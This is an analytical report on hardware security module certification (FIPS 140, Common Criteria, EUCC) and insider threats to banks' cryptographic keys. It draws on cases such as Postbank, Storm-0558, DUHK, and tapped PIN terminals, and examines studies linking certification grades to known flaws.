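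None of these accounts names the bank's HSM or its certificate, so we don't know which level the bank started from, and the effect of a higher level depends on that. FIPS Levels 3 and 4 ban loading or taking out secret keys by hand in plain form, but Levels 1 and 2 do not. If the printout came from a Level 2 module, a Level 3 module would have been harder to abuse, because someone would have had to print every component and bring them together. That upgrade would not have helped if the bank had generated the key on another computer or already kept all the components in one place. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 would mainly have improved the physical protection of the copy inside the HSM, which was not the copy that was stolen.

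The missing protection was splitting the key between people. Banks normally split a master key between several trusted managers, according to a security researcher quoted by FinTech Futures. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (2020), who had worked with HSMs, thought that either several privileged people had colluded or the bank had seriously broken the payment industry's rules. He thought the second was more likely.

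### Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Secretary of Commerce and the US ambassador to China. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The most complete public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US government and industry experts.

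The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's servers use such keys to sign tokens, short messages that prove a user has logged in. With the key, the group could sign its own tokens and enter a mailbox without a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens made it work for company and government accounts too. The US State Department noticed the intrusion first and told Microsoft.

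Microsoft does not know how or when the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation. In September 2023 the company said that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion in which the same group entered its network through the compromised laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. That would make the attackers outsiders using an insider's access, but Microsoft has no specific evidence for the connection.

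The value of a better module depends on how the key was taken, which is unknown. If the key leaked from the memory of an ordinary server, an HSM that never released it would have prevented the theft, whether certified at Level 3 or Level 4. If an insider copied the key during its creation, Microsoft needed more than one person in the room and a check on what they took away. A Level 4 enclosure would have helped only if someone had physically opened a module, and the Board reports no sign of that.

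The Board's account does show that Microsoft could have limited the damage by retiring the 2016 key in March 2021, as it had planned. The group could not then have used the key in 2023, however it had obtained it. But Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. No automatic alert told the responsible staff that an old key was still active. Retiring keys on time is the owner's job, and a module certified at any level will keep protecting and using a key that should have been replaced years ago.

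### Settings that drift

Even if the key never leaves the module, the bank may be running the module with settings the laboratory did not evaluate. Patel describes how easily this happens with Common Criteria products. The instructions for the certified configuration are often in a separate supplement, and administrators can run a product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Even with the security target to guide them, some evaluators who follow the instructions get stuck and have to reset the device to its factory state. Sometimes a setting also disappears when the device restarts.

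An administrator who does reach the certified configuration may later leave it for good reasons. He may enable an old cipher for one customer's outdated software, or change a setting to investigate a fault and forget to change it back. The product gives no warning. A dishonest administrator can make the same changes on purpose, and each will look like routine maintenance.

Patel's main remedy is a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules already have similar approved-mode indicators, and Janovsky and colleagues mention vendors that supply a tool for checking the whole configuration. A bank should run such checks regularly and have someone other than the HSM's administrator read the results. The checks would still miss a dangerous setting that the evaluated configuration allows.

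### Random numbers that passed

Some dangerous settings are present in the certified product because the standard never ruled them out. *Practical State Recovery Attacks against Legacy RNG Implementations* (Cohney, Green and Heninger, 2018) reports one such case, DUHK ("Don't Use Hard-coded Keys").

The flaw concerns a random number generator called ANSI X9.31, which FIPS 140 approved until January 2016. The generator has a fixed secret called the seed key, K, and an internal state, V, that changes at every step. It also reads the current time, T. To produce a random number R, it computes

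I = E(K, T)

R = E(K, I ⊕ V)

and then replaces V with a new state:

V′ = E(K, R ⊕ I)

An attacker who knows K needs only one output to predict all the others. He takes an R that the device has sent over the network, guesses when the device produced it, and computes I. From R and I he gets V′, and with V′ he can compute the next output once he guesses the next time. Device clocks are predictable enough that he can try the likely values.

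Security therefore depends on keeping K secret, which cryptographers had known since at least 1998. But neither FIPS 140-2 nor NIST's later description of the generator specified how a manufacturer should choose K. Some manufacturers wrote the same K into every unit's firmware. Anyone with a copy of the firmware could extract it, and the manufacturer's programmers could look it up.

Cohney and colleagues read the public certification documents of hundreds of products with this generator and found that twelve described a fixed seed key. They then attacked one of the products, a Fortinet gateway for encrypted company networks, and showed that someone who only records its traffic can decrypt it after a short computation. A dishonest network engineer at the company that owned the gateway would have been well placed to do that.

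The algorithm tests could not have caught this flaw, because a generator with a badly chosen K still computes the right answer for that K. These products ran exactly as certified, and the manufacturers had disclosed the flaw in public documents. Janovsky and colleagues cite the study as proof that carefully reading such documents by hand can expose vulnerable products. Twelve is probably an undercount, since readers can't tell how a manufacturer chose the seed key from a document that doesn't mention it.

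Taiwan's national identity cards had a different problem with randomness. The cards generated their own keys with built-in random number generators, and their sellers advertised the cards as certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 2. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers downloaded more than two million of the citizens' public keys and computed the private keys for 184 of them.

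For 103 keys, the method was simple. No two cards should ever choose the same secret prime for their RSA keys. If two cards share a prime p, so that their public products are

N₁ = p × q₁ and N₂ = p × q₂

then p is their greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly even though it could not factor either number alone. Many of the shared primes had visibly repeating patterns of bits. The researchers used these patterns to guess most of a prime in other keys and so recovered the remaining 81.

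It is less clear how these cards passed than it is for the fixed seed keys. A check inside the card could have rejected the most obvious patterns, so either the certified design had no adequate check or some issued cards did not run it. The failures were also rare. If one card in about 10,900 produces a weak key, a laboratory that generates keys on 100 cards has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. It would have to find the fault by studying the generator's design and raw output.

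A bank has far fewer HSMs than Taiwan has citizens, so a failure this rare would probably never affect it. If it did, guards and strong casings would not help, just as they don't help against ROCA.

### The certified version or the corrected one

A certificate also applies to a specific firmware version. When the vendor corrects a flaw, the owner may have to choose between the corrected version and the certified one. Patel describes certified fleets in which some devices have the correction but no longer match their certificate, while others match it but still have the published flaw.

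Under the Common Criteria, the scheme can extend a certificate to a product with minor changes through a maintenance update, without repeating the whole evaluation. The vendor analyses the changes in a confidential impact analysis report. Patel objects that this process is much slower than attackers. Owners of FIPS modules have the same problem. A US agency that installs a fix before the programme has accepted it is using unvalidated cryptography, and a full validation can take most of a year.

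Janovsky and colleagues looked for certified products with a known vulnerability that became public after certification and before a maintenance update. They found 25 such updates and read the documents by hand. All 25 discussed vulnerabilities in some way, but three things troubled the researchers:

- One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that the feature, which was off by default, would stay off.
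- Another corrected three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified in the first place.
- Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation and gave their reasons only in the confidential report.

The third practice is the hardest for a buyer to assess. A flaw can be legitimately out of scope, for example if it affects a web interface that the certified configuration disables. But a bank that uses the interface still has the flaw, and without the report it can't tell whether the argument applies to its own installation. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the reports and listing every vulnerability the vendor considered. Their sample is too small to show how common these practices are, and it leaves out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the public vulnerability database.

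For a bank worried about its staff, the corrected version will usually be the better choice. Once a flaw is public, a host administrator can read about it and may find a working attack online. The argument for staying with the certified version is that new firmware can introduce new flaws, as IBM's added payment commands did. Vendors therefore have reason to keep security corrections separate from new features, which would also make it easier for the scheme to accept the corrections quickly. Patel similarly advises vendors to design products so that corrections change the evaluated functions as little as possible.

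The bank should also check that its HSM refuses to go back to older firmware, which the card that Ledger's researchers attacked did not.

### Audits of people and procedures

FIPS 140 certification covers a module, not the procedures of the bank that uses it. This is not a fault in the scheme, just as the maker of a safe is not to blame if a bank leaves the combination on a desk. But a bank needs separate evidence about its procedures before it can conclude that insiders won't get the keys. Audits in several industries provide some of this evidence.

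Certificate authorities have the most developed checks on how keys are handled. Browser makers require them to pass regular audits, usually under European ETSI standards or WebTrust, a set of criteria maintained by the accounting profession. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, also has rules for the key ceremony, the formal procedure for creating a root key, on which all of an authority's certificates depend. The authority must write and follow a script, and the work must require several people, none of whom knows the whole secret. An independent auditor watches in person or reviews a video, then reports on whether the staff followed the script. The rules also require a certified module, so certification is one condition among several.

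The payment card industry's PIN security standard similarly requires dual control and split knowledge for the keys that protect PINs, along with records of every use of a key component. A companion standard covers the keys used in making cards. Assessors check the records and the storage. The reader who commented on the Postbank theft described how two organisations protect a key that they exchange in components. They send the components in tamper-evident packages on different days, and if anyone sees a component on the way, they discard the whole key and start again. A bank can also back up an HSM's master key across several smartcards kept in separate safes. Restoring the key takes at least two of the cards, and no one person can open more than one safe.

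An assessor who asked Postbank to account for every copy of its master key might have discovered the printout, and a properly run key ceremony would never have produced one. A higher FIPS level neither reveals such copies nor prevents them. But auditors mostly see records and rehearsed procedures. If a custodian photographs her key component between audits, the auditors will find no trace of it, and two custodians who do this can share their photographs.

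An audit also achieves little if nobody can act on the result. In 2019 the Reserve Bank made better controls at Postbank a condition, and the government later told parliament that Postbank had met it. In 2025 a Reserve Bank official still traced Postbank's compliance problems to how it managed its card keys. The Reserve Bank could have removed Postbank from the payment system, but the official explained that this would have left grant recipients unable to reach their money.

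## Who pays the evaluator, and what happens when a certified product fails

A laboratory that finds a serious flaw in an HSM has to report it to the company paying for the evaluation. If the flaw comes to light later, the scheme has to decide whether to withdraw a certificate it issued. Critics of certification think the money involved discourages laboratories from reporting flaws and schemes from withdrawing certificates.

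### The incentive argument

Under both FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it. A vendor wants its certificate soon and at low cost, so it will tend to pick the laboratory with the least demanding tests. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) make this argument in *Thinking inside the box* while explaining how two approved payment terminals turned out to be insecure. If they are right, strict laboratories should lose customers, and certified products should contain flaws that a motivated tester would have found quickly.

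Buyers could reward vendors for choosing strict laboratories by paying more for their products, but a bank can't easily tell which laboratories are strict. It sees the same grade on two HSMs and can't compare the work behind them, so the vendor gains nothing by choosing a strict laboratory.

Secrecy also makes a laboratory's work harder to judge, because the details of an evaluation mostly stay between the vendor, the laboratory and the certification scheme. Mistakes are therefore likely to surface only when outsiders break a product, and even then the public will probably have trouble finding out which laboratory missed the flaw.

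The party that relied on the certificate may also not bear the loss. A bank approves a payment terminal, a shop buys it, and a customer loses money when it fails. Economists call it moral hazard when people who run a system take less care because others bear the losses from its failures. We would then expect products to give the best protection to the secrets of whoever selects them, and operators to use certificates mainly to show, after a failure, that they were not to blame.

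### A paperclip and a needle

Drimer and colleagues examined two of the most widely used PIN terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. Visa had approved both. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions:

- defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal
- the terminal would detect a PIN-stealing bug
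- inserting a bug would take more than ten hours
- inserting a bug would cost more than $25,000

APACS, the UK banks' trade body, had also approved the Ingenico terminal. APACS used a Common Criteria protection profile that required the terminal to detect any added tapping device with high probability or respond to it automatically.

The Ingenico had a switch that reacted when someone opened the case, a sensor mesh covering a whole layer of its circuit board, and a processor sealed in resin. It also had a rear compartment for optional expansion cards that anyone could open, and the circuit board behind it had small holes. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through the compartment's wall and touched the line that carries data between the customer's card and the terminal. The paperclip left no marks on the outside, and the compartment had room for a small recorder. On the Dione, they drilled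 a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushed in a 4 cm needle.

With some practice, either tap took minutes. The line carried the PIN and card details unencrypted, which was enough to make a magnetic-strip card that worked in cash machines abroad. The researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's PIN, with the consent of the journalist and the shop owner. A dishonest shop assistant would have had plenty of time alone with the terminal to do this.

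Neither terminal met any of Visa's four conditions. Both protected the banks' own cryptographic keys fairly well, as the moral hazard argument predicts, but left the customers' PINs exposed. The banks could have issued cards that accept an encrypted PIN. The researchers estimate that choosing the simpler cards saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts.

### How the industry answered

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft of their paper to Visa, APACS, Ingenico, Verifone (which by then owned the Dione brand) and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the national Common Criteria scheme. Visa downloaded the paper but never replied. Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions, and Verifone referred them to the other organisations.

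APACS asked its first questions about the paper more than three months later, four days before the BBC broadcast. It denied that the evaluations were defective, argued that tampering was harder than the paper claimed, and pointed out that criminals had simpler methods. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson report in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a page of questions and answers, that the terminals stayed in service and APACS would not revoke its approval. APACS also considered the number of compromised terminals in Britain minimal, but the researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused the defendants of stealing eight-figure sums with tampered terminals.

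APACS refused to name the laboratory or release its report, saying it was "not aware of any widely recognised and credible evaluation methodology" that makes reports public. GCHQ, however, told the researchers that the Common Criteria require reports on certified products to be published. Both may have been right if GCHQ meant the public certification report and APACS meant the laboratory's confidential technical report.

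GCHQ also revealed in its reply that the Ingenico terminal had no Common Criteria certificate. A licensed laboratory had "evaluated" it for APACS, but no government body had reviewed the work, so the terminal was not "certified". GCHQ did not object to anyone calling an uncertified product "evaluated". A shopkeeper could hardly have known the difference, and the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banks rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

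The case is therefore strong evidence against the reliability of Visa's and APACS's approvals. It is much weaker evidence about full Common Criteria certification, because GCHQ never had the chance to catch the mistake.

### Bad incentives or bad engineering

A missed flaw does not prove that an evaluator was lenient. EUCLEAK took a specialist two years to work out, so an honest laboratory could have missed it. That explanation does not excuse missing a flaw that could be exploited with a paperclip. Other researchers had also described this type of weakness in a survey written mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico's own engineers.

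Drimer and colleagues also found an engineering explanation. Someone involved in designing a similar product told them that the individual parts had met or exceeded the industry's best practice, but nobody had explained to the designers how each part fitted into the security of the whole. The core specifications of the card system ran to 726 pages, the testing documents to 2,126, and Visa's additions to 810. The terminal had to protect the data line only if a bank had chosen certain options for its cards. A conscientious tester could have checked the mesh and the switch without realising that the data line mattered.

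The requirement may also have been impossible to meet. The researchers thought a criminal could record the same data by slipping a thin circuit into the card slot, though they had not built one, and they doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could prevent this. If they were right, an independent evaluator should have failed every terminal on the market. That would be very hard for a laboratory whose customers all make terminals, so incentives would still help explain why the terminals were certified.

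Large buyers can sometimes discipline suppliers themselves. In 2006, Shell withdrew its terminals from British filling stations after a fraud involving tampered terminals, and the supplier later left the business. Small shops had no such power, since most took whatever terminal their bank offered.

A bank that buys an HSM is in a position more like Shell's. It chooses the module and can lose a great deal if the master key leaks, as Postbank did when it had to replace its customers' cards. Moral hazard should therefore be weaker for HSMs than for shop terminals. Some remains because a bank that needs a certificate mainly to satisfy a regulator has little reason to ask how strict the laboratory was. If a host administrator steals PINs through the module's commands, the first losses also appear on customers' accounts.

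### What the Ware Report recommended

The vendor did not always choose the evaluator. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace most of the banking industry's certification standards back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. Its subject was how to protect classified information on computers that many people shared, and Willis Ware chaired the task force that wrote it. The report led to the Orange Book, a set of US government criteria for secure computers, which in turn influenced FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria. Murdoch and colleagues argue that several of Ware's recommendations got lost on the way:

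| Ware's recommendation | Later practice | Failure that Murdoch and colleagues connect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts acting for the authority responsible for the system test it | A commercial laboratory tests it, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory | The PIN terminals |
| Take care before adding uncertified parts to a system | Vendors often certify only one part of a system | The IBM 4758 and its unevaluated financial commands |
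| Inspect each installation, including the staff's procedures | FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria certify only the design | Certified products in unsuitable surroundings |
| Certify again periodically, as circumstances require | Approvals for PIN terminals expire, but usually after the vendor has stopped selling the product | Terminals that stay approved after criminals have learned to tamper with them |

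In Ware's scheme, a single authority ordered the tests, ran the computer and suffered if secrets leaked. It had good reason to want a strict evaluation, and Ware had no need to discuss publishing the results. In the payment industry, banks, card schemes, vendors and customers share the responsibility. According to Murdoch and colleagues, banks ask courts to accept certification as evidence against customers who dispute a transaction, but often withhold the reports, so the customer's expert can't check whether the evaluation covered the attack in question. Visa and MasterCard run checks similar to Ware's inspections of installations, but they keep the procedures and results private.

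The 4758's evaluation did not cover its financial commands. Including them would have helped only if the evaluator had tried to misuse them, because most of the weaknesses were in the specification itself.

The US National Security Agency carried out the Orange Book evaluations itself, without payment from vendors. In the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004), a panellist says of the systems the agency approved at level C2, "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". This is one person's verdict, but it suggests that an evaluator with no commercial motive can still produce an uninformative grade.

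### Accreditation, government review and reputation

Laboratories are not free to pass whatever they like, because they need accreditation and a government body usually reviews their reports before a certificate is issued. GCHQ told Drimer and colleagues that its direct involvement in each certification counters any race to the bottom. US and Canadian reviewers send questions back to laboratories and can catch a sloppy report by doing so. It is harder for them to notice that a laboratory never tried a particular attack, because the report does not mention it.

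The agencies' final sanction is to revoke a laboratory's licence. In 2008 Drimer and colleagues wrote that the agencies appeared never to have done this, and suspected that they feared undermining confidence in the system. Four years later Murdoch and colleagues still knew of no case. Perhaps no laboratory had deserved it, but laboratories are unlikely to worry much about a sanction that has apparently never been used.

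Repeat business might also reward rigour. A laboratory's licence is worth more than any one customer, so passing a bad product would be a foolish risk. A chip maker that supplies banks for decades would also want its evaluator to find flaws before they become public. This is quite plausible for smartcard chips, whose buyers are often large and well informed. However, Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards had lost them business. Laboratories have an interest in saying this, but it is also what one would expect from the incentive argument. Reputation can only reward rigour if buyers know which laboratory tested which product, and APACS would not reveal this.

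To change the incentives, Drimer and colleagues proposed a reward scheme for equipment that the public has no choice but to rely on. The certification body would pay $10,000 to anyone who found a vulnerability in an EAL3 product and $100,000 to anyone who found one in an EAL4 product. It would then lose money when the laboratories it supervises were careless, which would give it a reason to discipline them.

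### The case for secret reports

A laboratory's technical report on a smartcard chip may describe the chip's layout, its weakest points and the attacks that nearly worked. Publishing the report would save a criminal months of effort and lower the chip's rating, which depends partly on keeping those details secret.

This argument is strong for withholding detailed attack instructions but weak for the rest of what APACS withheld. The laboratory's name would not have helped anyone tap a terminal. Criminals were already tampering with terminals, and anyone could buy one for less than $20 and look inside. The secrecy mostly affected customers and courts, who had no other way to find out what the laboratory had tested.

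The manufacturer can dispute the attack scores before certification, so some of its employees must know them. Secrecy therefore also means that a dishonest engineer at the manufacturer may know the HSM's weakest point when the bank's security team does not. Schemes could reduce this imbalance by publishing the types of attack the laboratory tried, the time it spent and the lowest score, but not the instructions for the attacks. A low score would still help a thief, but much less than the full report would.

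### What happens to a flawed product under EUCC

The European Union's own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025. Its rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). They cover chips and HSMs as well as payment terminals like those with the paperclip problem. When someone discovers a possible flaw in a certified product, the procedure is as follows:

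1. The vendor records the flaw and analyses its effect. Vendors must publish a way for outsiders to report flaws.
2. Where the points system for attacks applies, the vendor calculates a score and takes the certificate's AVA_VAN grade into account.
3. If the flaw probably means that the product no longer matches its certificate, the vendor sends a report to the certification body without undue delay.
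4. If the vendor can repair the flaw, it proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If the flaw is exploitable and the vendor can't repair it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

These duties are much firmer than anything APACS accepted in 2008. But the vendor makes the first judgement about its own product, and the rules don't set a number of days for the analysis. The vendor also doesn't have to repair a "residual" vulnerability, which only an attacker stronger than the certificate assumes could exploit. The laser attack in the earlier scoring example would count as residual for a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5, so the certificate would remain valid even though the manufacturer's own engineer could carry it out with far less effort.

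A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and a national authority can extend this to a year in total. The vendor must tell its customers about the suspension and the reasons for it, apart from sensitive details. When a certificate is withdrawn, the vendor must register any flaw that is both publicly known and repaired. This duty does not cover flaws known only to the vendor and the scheme, or public flaws that remain unrepaired, although a bank would want to hear about both.

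The national authorities also check products without waiting for a complaint. Each year they must sample at least 4 per cent of certificates, chosen by risk. ENISA's public register, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, listed 112 certificates in July 2026, so the minimum would be about five products a year. The certification body that approved the product carries out the extra review, with help from the laboratory that tested it. This saves time because both already know the product, but they have to find their own mistakes, so a review by a different laboratory would be a better check.

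The rules for supervising the evaluators are stricter. Before a laboratory may evaluate products at the scheme's "high" level (AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5), the national authority must interview its staff and review at least one trial evaluation. Peers also assess certification bodies at that level at least every five years. ENISA publishes the results, including negative ones.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the scheme more open by requiring ENISA to publish each product's security target and certification reports to name the laboratory. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025), a private certification body's list, already gives each product's evaluator and current status. Under the amendment, if new attacks make it necessary to reassess an unchanged product and the product fails, the certification body must withdraw the certificate, though it may issue a new one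 with a different scope. This comes close to the recertification that Murdoch and colleagues wanted when criminals become more capable.

ENISA still does not have to publish the technical report, which contains the attack scores. The conditions for issuing a certificate also do not prevent the vendor from choosing the laboratory. EUCC therefore keeps the original conflict of interest and relies on supervision and publicity to control it.

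### How often evaluations fail

No public figure appears to exist for how many evaluations fail under FIPS 140 or the Common Criteria, or for how many certificates the schemes have withdrawn because of a security flaw. ENISA must show whether each EUCC certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, so researchers will eventually be able to count withdrawals in Europe, but the scheme is still too new for the count to mean much.

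The missing figure matters a great deal to a buyer. Suppose that vendors submit 100 HSMs, of which 20 have a serious flaw, and that every sound one passes. A lenient laboratory also passes 18 of the 20 flawed modules, while a strict one passes only 2. The share of flawed modules among those with a certificate is then

lenient: 18 / 98 ≈ 18 per cent

strict: 2 / 82 ≈ 2 per cent

Without any certificates, the bank's risk of choosing a flawed module would be 20 per cent. The lenient laboratory's pass barely lowers that risk, while the strict laboratory's pass cuts it to about an eighth of that level. But the bank sees only a list of certified products, which looks much the same whichever laboratory did the testing.

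Even a published failure rate could be misleading. Vendors usually fix the flaws a good laboratory finds and try again, so a strict laboratory could end up passing nearly everything. The number of serious flaws each laboratory found and had corrected before certification would be more informative. Laboratories must have these figures on file, and a bank placing a large order could ask the vendor for the figures on the HSM it is about to buy.

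## Whether higher grades go with fewer or milder flaws

Nobody publishes how many HSMs fail evaluation, but researchers can count the flaws later found in products that passed. Janovsky and colleagues compared these flaws with the products' grades across the whole Common Criteria list. They found almost no link between a product's grade and its number of known flaws, but a moderate link between its grade and how severe those flaws were.

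### Matching certificates to known flaws

The US National Vulnerability Database lists publicly known flaws and names the affected products in a standard format that gives vendor, product and version. Common Criteria certificates don't use this format, so the researchers wrote a program to match the 5,356 certificates they had collected with the database's product records. The program accepts a match only if the vendor names are identical, the main parts of the version numbers agree and the titles are similar enough.

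Two of the researchers checked the program's pairs for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89 per cent of the pairs correct. This precision figure covers only the pairs the program made. The program found a product record for 684 certificates, or 13 per cent. A certificate without a record appears to have no flaws, even if its product has some.

The program linked at least one known flaw to 88 active and 274 archived certificates. That is about 7 per cent of all certificates, but 53 per cent of those with a product record. Neither is a failure rate, because the 7 per cent figure includes unmatched products as if they had no flaws, and the 53 per cent figure may well be too high, since products often have a record because someone reported a flaw in them.

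About 41 per cent of the flaws were already public when the product received its certificate. Evaluators may have missed some of these, although even a shallow vulnerability analysis starts with a search of public sources, as Patel explains. In other cases, the vendor may have corrected the flaw in the certified version, or the flaw may lie outside the certification boundary. The program can't detect either. For the comparison with grades, Janovsky and colleagues counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid.

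### What a rank correlation measures

Grades have an order but no unit, so EAL4 is not "twice" EAL2. The researchers therefore used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares only orderings. They ranked the products once by grade and once by their flaws. If the two orders are identical, ρ is 1. If one is the exact reverse of the other, ρ is −1, and if there is no tendency either way, it is close to 0. For n products without ties,

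ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a product's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five products, whose flaws have severity scores between 0 and 10:

| Grade | Average severity | Rank by grade | Rank by severity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 8.1 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| EAL2 | 4.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EAL3 | 7.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| EAL4 | 5.0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| EAL5 | 6.2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

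The last column adds up to 26, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.3

The product with the lowest grade has the worst flaws, but the one with the mildest flaws is only at EAL2, and the EAL5 product falls in the middle. These exceptions are consistent with the weak correlation of −0.3.

### The correlations

The study compared flaws with the overall EAL and with nine of the separate requirements that make it up. These are some of the results, with an asterisk where the study's test found no significant negative link:

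| Grade | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02* | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN (search for vulnerabilities) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03* | −0.33 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06* | 0.14* |

The correlations with the number of flaws are tiny. With about 2,600 certificates, a correlation of −0.08 can be statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in rank. The poor matching could be obscuring a real link, since most certificates count as having no flaws only because the program found no record for them.

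Janovsky and colleagues call the severity correlations "strong". A common rule of thumb in the social sciences is that 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large, so most statisticians would probably call these moderate. Squaring them gives the share of variation in the severity ranking associated with the grade, about 8 per cent for EAL and 12 per cent for AVA_VAN. If both measures followed bell curves, the product with the higher EAL would have the milder flaws in about six out of ten pairs of flawed products with different EALs.

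The severity figures also come from far fewer products, because a product with no known flaw has no average severity. The published significance values imply a sample of about 190 certificates. At that size, the true correlation between EAL and average severity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to −0.41. The range should be wider if some certificates cover successive versions of the same product.

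Configuration management, which tracks versions and components, is as clearly linked to milder flaws as AVA_VAN, the requirement that evaluators try to break the product. Perhaps orderly vendors make fewer serious mistakes, an assumption behind the Common Criteria. But a higher EAL usually raises several requirements at once, so these data can't show which of them helps, or whether any does.

Products with higher grades for flaw remediation, which covers a vendor's procedures for receiving and correcting reports of flaws, had slightly more known flaws. The researchers tested only for negative links. The same test for a positive link would have given a significance value of about 0.006, which passes their threshold of 0.01. This is one result out of twenty and may be chance. Another possible explanation is that vendors who handle reports properly end up with more published flaws, in which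 case the number of flaws partly reflects how honest vendors are about them.

### Why milder flaws can still suit an insider

The study left out smartcards because their makers rarely use the public database. The program linked only two flaws, ROCA and the Titan attack, to 23 smartcard certificates. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smartcards make up 72 per cent of active certificates at EAL4 or above. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it removed most of the certificates in the upper half of the scale, including those for chips that laboratories attack for months.

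The group's software also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but the analysis code in sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis* computes these correlations only for Common Criteria certificates. The correlations therefore can't help a bank choose between FIPS 140 Level 3 and Level 4.

The same code puts all the remaining product types into one comparison, which can make grade and severity correlate even if evaluation has no effect. Suppose flaws in routers have an average severity of 8 and flaws in operating systems an average of 6, at every grade. If vendors mostly certify routers at EAL2 and operating systems at EAL4, higher grades will go with milder flaws. National schemes also differ. As Patel notes, evaluations against a US-style protection profile assume an attacker with only basic attack potential, so a low AVA_VAN grade may partly reflect where the vendor wanted to sell its product.

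For the insider question, the scoring of severity is the biggest problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System marks a flaw down if the attacker needs physical access, as with EUCLEAK, or privileges. Take a flaw that exposes all of a device's secrets but doesn't let anyone change or disable anything. Under version 3.1 of the formula, it scores:

- 7.5 if a stranger can exploit it easily over the network
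- 4.6 if the attacker has to touch the device
- 4.4 if the attacker must already be a highly privileged user of the machine

The bank loses the same secrets each time, and its host administrator already has the privileges that lower the last score.

A higher grade could therefore go with a lower average severity precisely because evaluation removes the flaws that outsiders use and leaves the others. Suppose that 100 modules with a low grade have 20 network flaws scoring 7.5 and 20 administrator flaws scoring 4.4, an average of about 6.0. A more thorough evaluation finds 18 of the network flaws and none of the administrator flaws. The average in the higher grade is then

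(2 × 7.5 + 20 × 4.4) / 22 ≈ 4.7

Severity could fall a good deal while a dishonest administrator could still attack as many modules as before. Nobody knows whether this happened in the real data. Researchers could find out by grouping the known flaws by the access each requires, which the database records, and calculating the correlation within each group. This would take little work, though the groups would be small.

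### Other studies of certified products

In an earlier study, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier manually looked up databases certified at a single grade, EAL4+. They found known flaws in 25 per cent of those whose vendors kept the certificate up to date through the maintenance process, and in 85 per cent of the others. The researchers don't claim that the flaws were in the certified configuration, and the sample was probably small, since one of their charts shows only 13 databases at this level. Careful vendors may also be more likely to maintain their certificates. Still, the gap suggests that a buyer can learn more from what a vendor does after certification than from a small difference in grade.

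*Chain of trust* studies how certified products depend on each other, using 2,712 references between 5,394 certificates and a program trained to distinguish references to reused components from references to earlier versions. About 62 per cent of smartcard products refer to another certified product because they reuse a component or its evaluation. By November 2023, the ten most widely reused products, all chips, affected 23 per cent of valid smartcards.

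More widely reused products tend to have higher EALs, with a rank correlation of 0.23. This is sensible, since a chip that many others rely on deserves a more thorough evaluation, but it also means that a flaw missed at a high grade can do the most damage. The most reused product was an Infineon chip with the library behind ROCA, and 77 other products depended on it directly or indirectly. The researchers examined 15 groups of connected products and estimated that a critical flaw in the most reused product would, on average, probably reach about 70 per cent of its group. Anyone who calculates failure rates from certificates has to allow for this, because 16 of the 23 flawed smartcard certificates come from a single mistake, ROCA.

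Products with the same grade can also rely on tests of very different ages. German and Dutch rules require reassessment of the oldest part of a layered smartcard every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1 per cent of Dutch products exceeded this limit, compared with 23 per cent of German ones, though some reassessments may have gone unpublished.

The group then published a 2025 paper on almost six thousand certificates, which also covers trends in average assurance levels and in how long certificates last. According to the abstracts in sec-certs' *Research*, neither of the two later papers repeats the comparison between grades and flaws.

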